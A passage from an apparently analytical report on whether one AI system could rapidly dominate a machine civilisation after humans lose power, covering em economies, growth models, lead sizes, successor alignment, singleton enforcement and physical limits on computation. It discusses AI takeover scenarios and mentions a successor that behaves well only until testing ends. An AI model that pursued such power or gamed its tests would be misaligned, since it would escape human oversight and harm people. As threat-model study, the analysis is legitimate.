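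If Hanson is right about growth modes, each new one gives somebody a chance to pull ahead. He himself warned that a small part of the old economy could use a head start in a faster mode to take over most of the world. Suppose a group with a millionth of the world's output starts doubling every two weeks while everybody else doubles every 15 years. The group needs about 20 doublings to match the rest of the world, which takes 40 weeks. A foom then depends on whether the others can adopt the new method within that time.

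Hanson notes that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, but that farming and industry produced much more even results. Britain, for example, industrialised first and gained a huge empire, but it never outweighed the rest of the world combined. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information becoming easier to copy.

### An economy of emulated minds

In the debate, Hanson called brain emulation the largest technological disruption he considered more likely than not. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the economy he expects it to produce. An "em" is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Once an em can do a job, its owner can copy it as often as the hardware allows. Competition between copies pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. Most ems are copies of a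 few hundred exceptionally productive people, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human.

Humans in this world can't compete for work, so they retire on whatever investments they hold, while an em economy they barely follow doubles every month or so. This is a human exit by this report's definition, though a comfortable one for people with savings. It isn't a foom, because ems work for many competing firms and clans, none of which rules the rest.

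Hanson expects ems, like other AI systems, to respect human property in order to keep the peace among themselves. Yudkowsky objected that people keep agreements partly from an evolved sense of honour, and that a truly selfish population would need far more policing. Hanson replied that selfish people would find it harder to cooperate in small groups, but that large-scale cooperation already depends on institutions. Ems are copies of people, so they would probably inherit both the sense of honour and the institutions. AI systems with no human ancestry might inherit neither, so *The Age of Em* is a better guide to the first generation of successors than to later ones.

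The gains from ems could be shared less evenly when ems first arrive than in the economy the book describes. Ems require good brain scans, good models of brain cells and cheap computers, and Hanson explained in Hanson and Yudkowsky why the order matters. If cheap computers come last, ems replace human workers gradually as hardware prices fall. If the last breakthrough in modelling cells comes when computers are already cheap, the group that makes it could gain enormous wealth at once. The same could happen in any later transition where one missing idea holds back a large stock of machines.

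Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. He thinks another change of comparable size might then follow, but says little about what it would be. A foom after human exit could therefore come very soon for the few humans still watching, even though ems would have lived through a long history by then.

### Fast growth without a leader

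Growth can accelerate enormously without any one system taking the lead. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes how this could happen. In ordinary growth models, machines add to output and some of that output is invested in more machines, but a shortage of workers slows the cycle. If machines can replace workers well enough, the shortage disappears and the models typically predict explosive growth. This cycle runs through the whole economy and works equally well whether the machines have one owner or many.

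Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times today's rate, so even a "slow" takeoff involves very fast growth. In the fast takeoff he argues against, growth goes from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at around 30 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether the test describes any likely future. Yudkowsky expects output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence suddenly ends human history. He points out that a small technical difference can have a huge effect. For example, the first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not already fly at a fifth of the Flyer's speed. He also thinks regulation will keep weaker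 AI from affecting output much. A vaccine might take a day to design, but bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time before it can be used.

That last argument is much weaker after humans exit. In an economy where machines approve each other's designs in seconds, a useful improvement should be in use almost immediately, so rivals would have a better chance of noticing when one system began to pull ahead. The point about thresholds still holds because it concerns the technology rather than the people who regulate it.

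Christiano's test alone can't detect a foom, because output could double gradually while one firm captured the entire gain. The test would also need shorter time periods in a civilisation whose output already doubles every month. For example, it might be whether output doubles over four days before it first doubles in one day.

Barnett, whose definition of foom opened this report, has a different reason for doubt. Technologies depend on other technologies. An AI that wanted some decisive weapon, such as advanced nanotechnology, would have to invent the tools for making it, then the tools for making those tools, and so on, all without the rest of civilisation. He compares this to one person in 1950 trying to invent the microprocessors of 2023. An AI only moderately smarter than the smartest humans couldn't do it. He therefore thinks a foom would require a sudden jump, which he puts at more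 than a 10,000-fold increase within one year in the effective computing power behind the largest AI system. (Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.)

He sees no likely source for such a jump before AI has transformed the economy. Companies already buy hardware about as fast as they can, so nobody is leaving a huge increase in scale untried. Famous breakthroughs often had clear precursors or came when few people worked on AI. He also expects ordinary AI to spread so quickly that it displaces humans from power before any system can foom. He expects its spread to make the world more advanced too, and so harder to overtake.

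Only some of this applies to a later foom. The limits on hardware spending are those of the present economy. A commenter replied to Barnett by citing a takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson. In the model's median scenario, software efficiency rises a million-fold in the year when automation becomes complete. That is far above Barnett's threshold, although it follows five years of double-digit economic growth. Barnett's argument about tools applies better, and in one way it gets stronger. A system trying to overtake a machine civilisation would have to outdo a much longer chain of inventions, which the other systems would keep extending. The argument fails only if the system already controls most of that chain.

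### What a lead is worth

Suppose all AI systems grow along the same exponential curve, and one is ahead by a time L. If capability doubles every D, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as a rival. If capabilities simply add up across systems, the leader needs a lead of more than D × log₂N to outweigh N equal rivals together. The table gives both figures, using 100 rivals as an example.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month lead | Lead needed to outweigh 100 equal rivals |
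|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times | 6.6 years |
| One month | 8 times | 6.6 months |
| One week | about 8,000 times | 6.6 weeks |

A three-month lead gives almost no advantage in the first case and an overwhelming one in the last. So fast growth makes any fixed delay more dangerous, even if the growth is shared and starts with many equal competitors. If Hanson's forecast of a doubling time of about two weeks is right, a follower in a field of 100 is in danger if it falls more than about 13 weeks behind.

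But if every system keeps doubling its capability at the same rate, one that is eight times as capable as its rivals today will still be eight times as capable in a century. It can come to dominate them only if its doubling time shortens while theirs stays the same, or if growth speeds up for everyone, so that the same time lag covers more doublings. Hanson's transitions between growth modes could cause either.

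The length of a lead also depends on how fast everyone can react. Yudkowsky imagined emulated researchers running at ten thousand times human speed. A fifty-minute lead would give them almost a year of thinking time, perhaps enough to extend the lead with further improvements. But their rivals would also have almost a year to notice and copy the first improvement. If copying speeds up as much as research does, the ratio L/D stays the same and the leader gains nothing from the faster pace. The dangerous delays are the ones that don't shrink, such as the time needed to build a factory or discover a well-kept secret.

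In the same essay, Yudkowsky explained why a lead in one technology may not bring victory, using the example of a race to build factories that can copy themselves. A group that succeeded a week before anyone else might not be able to take over the world, even though some estimates have such machines spreading across the Earth in two days. The factories wouldn't come with weapon designs. Self-copying also comes in degrees, so other countries would have factories that could make 90 or 99 per cent of their own parts, along with their old nuclear missiles. He was willing to believe that nobody would get a sudden advantage from nanotechnology developed in this way, but much less willing to believe it of AI, which could also take over the design work.

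### Leads after humans have gone

During the debate, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leaks, shared standards and competitors' dependence on each other's products keep the lead small. The lead is larger when their resources differ greatly or when designs depend on a few crucial choices. Several of these factors would work differently without humans.

People are a major source of leaks because they change jobs, publish papers and talk to friends. A firm staffed entirely by copies of one loyal AI might therefore keep its secrets longer. But any leak could be more complete, because a thief who stole the AI system's files would also get the skilled workers. Someone who steals blueprints from a human factory still has to find people who can run it. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. A system that kept its best methods on a few isolated machines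 might stay ahead for a long time, but it would have trouble using those methods across a large economy.

The need to trade probably weakens most. Humans specialise partly because each of us can master only a few occupations. One AI could make a million copies of itself and train each for a different job, gaining the benefits of specialisation without relying on others. It would still need mines, power stations and chip factories, and as long as others owned those, they could refuse to sell or could demand a share of the gains. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest when ownership of physical industry is widely spread. Yudkowsky's warning that races become less stable as competitors take over their own supply chains applies best to a system that has already bought or built most of what it uses.

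Alliances could make up for some of this. A leader eight times as capable as each of its 100 rivals would still face a combined force more than twelve times its own. The rivals could pool their research as well as their weapons. But they would struggle to trust each other, because every member has a reason to hold back its best discovery. Yudkowsky's example was a partner who secretly knows how to run minds ten times faster than anyone else. Hanson proposed that competitors own shares in each other, so that they would mind less who won. That works only if somebody can make the winner pay, as courts and governments do now. After human exit, AI systems would have to enforce such contracts, and a leader strong enough to defeat all the others could refuse to honor them.

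The loss of human law might free leaders from the competition law that restrains large firms, but it might also remove the patents and trade secrets that protect them. Hanson also warned that a race can become a total war because enough participants believe it is one. Firms that expect peaceful trade let themselves depend on each other, which helps keep the peace, while firms that expect war hoard their discoveries and make everything themselves, which makes a small lead matter most. AI systems that had just displaced humans by force might well start out expecting war.

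Copying discoveries can keep capabilities similar far more easily within one solar system than across a civilisation spread over many stars. A message takes at most about 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, and roughly four hours to reach Neptune. But the nearest star system is 4.2 light years away, so a civilisation there would learn of any discovery made here at least 4.2 years late. If capability doubled every year, that delay alone would put it behind by a factor of 18. If capability doubled every month, the factor would be over a thousand trillion, unless growth had slowed long before.

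## The case that AI systems would avoid or forbid self-improvement

The arguments so far, both for a single winner and for shared growth, assume that AI systems will improve themselves if they can. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He accepts the usual reasons why humans should fear an AI more capable than themselves, and argues that these reasons apply equally to an AI that could build a more capable one. He uses "fear" loosely, since his argument only requires a system to act as if it had goals and preferred not to lose to a stronger competitor.

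Omohundro predicted that AI systems would be careful about changing themselves. Salib goes further and expects most of them to refuse to improve themselves until they can solve successor alignment, the problem of making a more capable successor share their goals.

### Why copying the goal is not enough

Salib imagines an AI whose job is to make paper clips. It builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the steel collector soon starts dismantling the computers that the first AI runs on. Giving the successor the same goal might not solve the problem, because training normally rewards a system for what that system does itself. If each AI gets credit only for its own paper clips, the first AI has to compete with a stronger successor for the same metal.

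The first AI could instead tie both systems to one shared score, so that each gains whenever the other does. Salib thinks this fails too, because a system's real goals may differ from the score it was trained on, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment he cites, a system learned to open chests with keys where there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI that earned its reward by bending wire into clips might come to care about bending, while its successor might find casting more efficient and come to care about that instead. The first AI would then consider the metal its successor used wasted, even though the successor made more clips.

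The first AI can't simply copy its real goals into its successor either, because they are spread across billions of numerical parameters that nobody knows how to read. Rewriting its own code doesn't avoid the problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, explains that to such an agent, its future self is just another part of its environment. The survey calls the general problem "robust delegation".

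Salib acknowledges that unreadable goals are a feature of current machine learning and that other kinds of AI might not have them. This exception matters for a foom long after humans have gone, because nobody knows how AI systems will build minds by then.

### Three abilities and their order

Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align the improved system. The table lists the six possible orders and his initial rating of the danger each poses to humans.

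| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves at first, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
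| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

A simpler rule explains most of the table. Fear holds a system back only while it can improve itself and sees the risk but can't yet align the result. That happens only when the ability to align comes last. It is therefore hard to see why the order "see risk, align, improve" should be much safer than "align, see risk, improve". In both cases the AI can align a successor before it can build one, so it has no reason to wait once it can build one.

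Salib expects AI systems to become able to recognize the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the result, because he thinks each ability requires most of the one before. To recognize the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have conflicting ones. To improve itself, it must also be able to do advanced AI research. Aligning the result is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goals. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib found the same pattern in GPT-4, which could explain the risk but didn't seem very good at AI research. He predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability if AI systems could influence whether it continued.

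So far AI systems have had little say in whether AI is improved. Willison (2026) noted that coding agents took off among OpenAI's own researchers in 2026. This doesn't refute Salib, because humans still direct the work and he excludes tools that have no model of their own goals. But it does point to a weakness in his argument, because an agent asked to speed up a piece of software will usually do it without considering whether the software will help to train a rival. If a civilisation divides AI research into thousands of such tasks, it could build a more capable system without any agent deciding to take the risk.

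Once humans have left the picture, AI systems will probably be well past the level where Salib expected the pause. Whether they keep improving themselves then depends on whether they have solved successor alignment for the next level up. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short essay with the same thesis, makes an exception for AIs that have solved it. Salib's pause also ends once an AI finds a solution. Because the foom question has no deadline, the pause prevents a foom only if no solution exists or something else intervenes.

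Even a good solution might leave some risk at every upgrade. To be about 90 per cent confident of keeping its goals through 1,000 upgrades, a system would have to limit the risk of each one to 1 in 10,000. Checking that carefully would lengthen each round of self-improvement and give rivals more time to catch up.

### Trusting a successor that reasons as you do

An AI might try to remove the doubt by proving mathematically that its successor will behave well. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve others in turn, like a pattern of tiles repeating across a floor. The most straightforward design runs into a difficulty that they call the Löbian obstacle:

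1. The first AI acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.
2. The successor will be cleverer, so the first AI can't work out in advance what it will do. It knows only that the successor will have proved each of its actions safe.
3. To conclude that those actions really are safe, the first AI needs a general principle: whatever these axioms prove is true.
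4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, concerns axioms strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such axioms prove "if these axioms prove S, then S is true" for some statement S, they also prove S itself.
5. Axioms that proved the general principle would therefore prove every statement, including 1 = 2, and would be worthless.

The first AI therefore can't give blanket approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It may be able to approve one that uses weaker axioms, but each later generation would then need weaker axioms than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical workarounds but did not fully solve the problem. The same problem affects several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two replacements for them.

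The obstacle is much less serious for an AI that doesn't insist on proof. *Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, credits Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper also sketches a result about an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once, in a world where only its outward behaviour affects how well it does. For every plan that includes modifying itself, another produces the same behaviour without the modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself.

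Demski and colleagues call this unsatisfying, because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later self. Their version for an agent that decides one situation at a time assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Neither version covers a successor that can find plans its maker could not, which is the case that matters most for a foom.

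An AI could test a new system without proving anything about it, as human developers do. Tests can catch many faults, but a successor that recognises a test might behave well only until the test is over. A careful AI would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### Reasons to go ahead anyway

Some improvements, such as making more copies of itself or moving to faster chips, seem to leave an AI's goals unchanged. Salib replies that if an AI's goal is to maximise the amount of metal it personally bends, a copy would want to do the bending instead, and so would be a competitor. He also suggests that speed can change what a mind wants. An emulated human brain running at enormous speed would face different opportunities and trade-offs from the original, and would find the slow physical world hard to deal with.

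These replies show that copying and speeding up carry some risk, but Salib himself regards faster hardware as a relatively safe improvement. An AI whose goal doesn't refer to itself, such as keeping a particular law in force, could probably trust its copies fairly well. A group of copies that got enough computers quickly enough might therefore foom without solving successor alignment. Its rivals could also copy themselves, so the group would need a source of hardware that they lacked.

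A system might also recognise that an upgrade could change its goals, and accept that risk. Suppose that an AI has a 50 per cent chance of achieving its goals as it is. An upgrade would raise the chance to 80 per cent if its goals survived and reduce it to zero if they did not. The upgrade is worth the risk if the goals have more than a 62.5 per cent chance of surviving. Suppose next that a rival is about to upgrade, and that the first AI's chance will fall to 20 per cent if it does not upgrade too. It should now go ahead if its goals have more than a 25 per cent chance of surviving. Rivals can therefore push each other into upgrading even when they would all prefer that nobody did.

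Salib notes that human laboratories justify their haste by pointing to competitors, but he thinks AI systems might cooperate better. Few systems would be able to improve themselves at first, and small groups agree more easily. Some might be copies that could predict each other's choices. The systems might also show each other their code.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) gives a mathematical example of cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If a proof existed that both cooperate, each would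 find it and cooperate. The axioms therefore prove that if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem they then prove that both cooperate. Löb's theorem also stops an AI from fully trusting its successor, but here it allows two equals to trust each other. If the axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Salib concedes that this works only if each AI can understand the relevant parts of the other's code. That is in tension with his argument that AI systems would fear improving themselves, which depends on AI minds being hard to read. If AI systems could read each other well enough to rely on a promise, they would already have some of the tools for checking a successor. Both claims can be true if an equally capable system is much easier to check than a more capable one. AI systems might also verify a treaty by inspecting computers,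 chip factories and electricity use, which wouldn't require reading each other's minds.

### One careless system

Salib's argument is about what most systems would do, but a single exception could be enough. Suppose 100 AI systems could each build a dangerous successor, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of refraining. The chance that all refrain is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 systems, it is about 1 in 23,000. The system that goes ahead will tend to be one that underestimates the risk or doesn't care about it, so the caution of a typical system offers little protection.

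The result changes completely if the systems don't decide independently or if others can stop them.

| Arrangement | Chance that no dangerous successor appears |
|---|---|
| 100 independent systems | 37% |
| 1,000 independent systems | 0.004% |
| 1,000 systems in ten families, with all copies in a family deciding alike | 90% |
| 1,000 copies that all decide alike | 99% |
| 1,000 independent systems, with enforcers that stop 99% of attempts | 90% |

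Copies that always decide alike make only one decision, however many there are. Real copies would be less uniform because they would have different jobs, information and experiences. But they would still share any mistake, so if one went ahead with self-improvement, the rest might do so at the same moment. That would be dangerous, but it might lead to shared growth rather than a foom, since no copy would have a head start.

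Enforcement helps even when the systems have nothing in common, but it has to keep working. If the last row describes one century, the chance of ten such centuries without a failure falls to 37 per cent. The argument from unlimited time therefore applies to bans too, unless the chance of failure in each century shrinks fast enough.

### Rules that might last for millions of years

A "singleton", a term Bostrom introduced, could enforce such a ban. *What is lock in* gives his definition as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be one AI, a world government, or a treaty organisation with enough force behind it. Hoffman argues in *Paths to singleton* that an established singleton would have both the motive and the ability to suppress any comparable power, and concludes that singletons are always stable.

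Many human rulers have had the same motive and lost power anyway, so "always" is too strong. But *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives reasons why an order run by digital minds could last far longer. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Human regimes have fallen to foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies and coups by their own supporters. A world order run by AIs would have no foreign enemies on Earth. Its officials needn't age or die, and if they are loyal, it would have no army or police force that could change sides.

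Such an order could also preserve its rules exactly. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of corruption before the next check, and the order restores whatever value most copies show. With five copies, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 checks, and with nine copies, about once in 80 million. This assumes the errors are independent, so the copies must be far enough apart that one earthquake or meteorite can't destroy them all. The order could store whole minds in the same way and consult them whenever a rule was unclear.

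Preserving a rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will go on obeying it. AI officials have to learn new facts and skills, and this learning might gradually change their goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several remedies:

- The order could frequently reset officials to an earlier state that it has thoroughly tested.
- For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and compare their answers.
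- Officials that had learned a great deal could work under supervisors that had learned less and were therefore less likely to have drifted.
- In the extreme case, the order could forbid troublesome lines of thought or halt technological progress altogether.

Supervision is hardest when the official is much more capable than the supervisor, who may not understand what the official is doing. They suggest that a dominant order might therefore have to prohibit every AI more capable than its own. An order that wanted to preserve any rule, even one unrelated to AI, would then have a reason to ban runaway self-improvement.

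They consider the argument solid on preserving information and fending off challengers, but are less sure that anyone can align AI systems and keep them aligned. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stop changing. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. He named lock-in as a weak point of that case in *Weak point in “most important century”* and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

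Aliens or the exhaustion of usable energy could end even a very stable order. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also worry that a hacker could do more damage to a centralised world than to a divided one, and that emigrants could leave for space and build a rival civilisation beyond the order's reach. A civilisation that stops inventing too early might also fail to leave Earth before the Sun destroys it. A ban that allows ordinary learning needs rules to distinguish it from self-improvement, and a clever system might keep finding ways to improve itself that the rules count as learning.

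They also assume that the order starts out dominant and can produce loyal AI systems, and they explicitly leave aside whether stable institutions could arise after an AI takeover. Misaligned AI systems that had displaced humans would have to solve alignment themselves before they could create loyal systems to maintain such an order. But they would only need to align systems about as capable as themselves, which should be easier than aligning more capable ones.

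A ban on self-improvement is therefore most likely if AI systems can align systems as capable as themselves but not more capable ones. They would then have a reason to fear stronger successors, and could use loyal systems of equal capability to enforce the ban. If they learned to align more capable systems before a ban was in place, that fear would disappear and each could start improving itself.

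### Whether a ban would need a foom first

An AI could create a singleton by fooming and then forbidding anyone else to do the same, but that ban would come too late to prevent the first foom. A singleton could prevent the first foom if it formed without one, which could happen in at least two ways. One power could gain ground too slowly for its rise to count as a foom, or many powers could agree to create an enforcer. The argument for lock-in works equally well for an enforcer created by agreement, since it requires only that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and enable it to defend itself.

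AI systems might reach agreements more easily than human states do. Hoffman describes a negotiated surrender in which the stronger of two AIs rewrites its own goals to include some of the weaker one's. If the weaker AI held 30 per cent of their combined resources, the merged system might devote up to 30 per cent to the weaker AI's aims. Both would avoid a war. A series of such mergers could end in a singleton even if no AI had become more intelligent. A rapid merger would literally fit this report's definition of foom, because a tightly coordinated group would suddenly become more powerful than everyone else. But the group would be combining power its members already had, and no member would have rapidly become more capable than the others.

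The order needn't be permanent from the start either. Its founders could aim for a few decades of stability, then use that time to secure the next few centuries. The yearly risk of failure could then keep falling, as it must for a ban to last. But the founders can't put off the ban indefinitely, because a common rule may become permanently impossible once independent groups leave for distant stars. If the ban is in place before then, each expedition could carry the rule and the means to enforce it.

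The enforcer itself may be the greatest danger. It has to recognise and defeat forbidden systems, so the civilisation's members might let it keep improving while they do not. If it started with a tenth of the total power, it would be more powerful than all the others combined after just over three doublings. If those doublings came quickly, the enforcer itself would have foomed. To prevent this, the members would have to limit the enforcer's improvement too, or keep enough control over its computers and energy to stop it.

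## The case that self-improvement runs out of room

A ban would stop AI systems from improving themselves while better designs remained undiscovered. A civilisation might also reach a point where it needs no ban because few better designs are left. Sceptics of foom argue that improvement gets much harder long before that point, and physical limits mean it must stop somewhere. Both arguments are stronger the later a foom is supposed to happen.

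Thorstad (2024) makes the sceptical case most fully in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond humans. He grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he doubts that growth can stay fast through so many rounds of improvement, because fast growth often fades. For example, a 1960 model predicted that the world's population would grow ever faster and become infinite in 2026, but a 2019 United Nations projection shows it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

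Thorstad thinks the claim starts out improbable, so it needs very strong evidence. A late foom is a somewhat more modest claim, because the winner only has to outgrow the other AI systems of its time. But it still requires a burst of rapid improvement, so Thorstad's reasons for doubting such bursts apply to it too.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s.

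Much of the evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). They define research productivity as the growth rate that research achieves divided by the number of researchers, which they estimate by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Their best-known example is the computer chip. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Each researcher in 2014 was adding about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. If the industry's spending is counted in other ways, the fall is between 8-fold and 26-fold.

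"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found similar declines in most other areas it examined. Research on better corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but yields did not rise any faster. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. But a new field can get easier before it gets harder. In cancer research, the number of years of life saved per publication was higher in the mid-1980s than in 1975, and declined only afterwards.

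Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking. He grants that they would have one advantage. Human researchers need more and more time to learn what is already known, while machines are much better at storing large amounts of knowledge.

The best reply is that the number of AI researchers can grow much faster than the number of human ones. Chip research became 18 times less productive while chips became roughly three million times denser, a small decline for so much progress. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each 1 per cent improvement in chips lowered research productivity by about 0.2 per cent. At that rate, the industry needs only about 15 per cent more researchers to keep up the same pace after each doubling in chip performance. AI researchers run on chips, so if each doubling lets a civilisation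 run twice as many of them, its research force grows by much more than the required 15 per cent and progress speeds up.

The same reply fails if all research is like research in the wider economy. There, each 1 per cent improvement lowered research productivity by about 3.4 per cent, so each doubling needs more than ten times as many researchers as the last, and twice as many AI researchers would fall far short. Thorstad's argument concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI systems can supply, so it does not settle which case AI resembles. Settling that takes growth equations and measurements of AI research itself. The reply also stops working once chips stop improving, because a civilisation can then add AI researchers only by building more chips and power stations.

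### Slow steps and awkward scales

Thorstad also argues that one slow step can hold back the whole process, as Amdahl's law implies. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates this with a program that chooses which hypotheses to test. With perfect choices, the program finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and digital, but needed 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. The simulation assumes that intelligence cannot shorten a test, although real researchers can sometimes replace an experiment with a calculation. It therefore illustrates the bottleneck but does not show how common it is.

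However, slow steps such as building new factories delay every AI system in a civilisation. If the delays are equally long, they slow growth without stopping one system from pulling ahead, though they do give the others more time to notice and respond.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in each field.

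Whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one, for beginners and masters alike, so equal steps up the rating scale multiply a player's odds against any fixed opponent. Chalmers (2010) argues more generally in *The Singularity* that an argument for explosive growth can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. For a foom, the relevant measure is which side would win a conflict. A steady rise in ratings could be enough to win, as long as rivals did not rise at the same rate.

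### How long the gains must last

Chalmers, a philosopher, considered diminishing returns well before Thorstad wrote. His argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers how the thesis might fail if a 10 per cent gain led to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent and so on. This endless series of gains would add up to only about 21 per cent.

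But the thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence. If that means 100 times human intelligence, and each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, getting there from human level takes 49 generations. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle within AI research itself, but he sees no reason why they should set in just above human level.

Thorstad replies that Chalmers has hardly any evidence for proportional gains over even that many steps. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer with design abilities that Chalmers considers only somewhat greater than an average person's. Thorstad answers that this shows high returns at a single moment, when the field was new and nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He has a similar complaint about Bostrom, who modelled an explosion in which every gain makes the next one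 easier. Bostrom supported this model by supposing that a roughly constant effort had been doubling the capability of computers every 18 months, but the effort was far from constant, given the 18-fold rise in chip research.

Thorstad's criticism is stronger against a late foom. An AI that starts level with 100 equal rivals also needs roughly a 100-fold gain to outweigh them all, which takes about 49 generations of 10 per cent improvement. It has to find these improvements after its civilisation has made the easy discoveries, and it has to keep its rivals from copying them. We can infer very little about returns that late from evidence about Turing's time or ours.

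### The limits that physics sets

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy needed to erase information. A bit of memory can be in either of two states, and erasing it puts it in a fixed one of the two, regardless of which it was in before. This lowers the memory's entropy (roughly, its disorder). By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 for each bit, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

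Another limit applies even to a computer that erases nothing. To carry out a logical step, a physical system has to change from one state to a clearly different one, and its energy E limits how fast it can do so. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), building on a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, gives the maximum as 2E/πħ steps per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, could carry out about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* extends the calculation to all the matter in the universe, and the total is still finite.

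A civilisation can also grow by using more matter and energy, but it cannot spread faster than light. After t years, it can have reached only what lies within a sphere of radius t light years, so its resources grow at most with the cube of time. Even slow exponential growth would eventually exceed that limit. Doubling the sphere's volume means increasing its radius by about 26 per cent. After 1,000 years of expansion at the speed of light, the next doubling would take at least 260 years, and after 10,000 years at least 2,600. Our galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so growth would slow down sooner.

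### Counting the doublings left

Landauer's limit gives a rough idea of how much more efficient ordinary chips can become. Nvidia's Blackwell generation of AI chips draws about 1,000 watts and can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit calculations per second, which is 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per calculation. Suppose each calculation passes through about a thousand logic gates and each gate erases about one bit. The minimum energy per calculation is then 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Today's chip uses about 174,000 times as much, which leaves room for 17.4 doublings. At one doubling every two years, chips would reach the limit in about 35 years.

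The assumption about erased bits has a fairly small effect on the result. If each calculation erased 100 bits, there would be 20.7 doublings left, and if it erased 10,000, there would be 14.1. In surroundings at 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of deep space, the limit is 100 times lower, which adds 6.6 doublings. A refrigerator on Earth would not bring this gain, because it would use at least as much energy as it saved.

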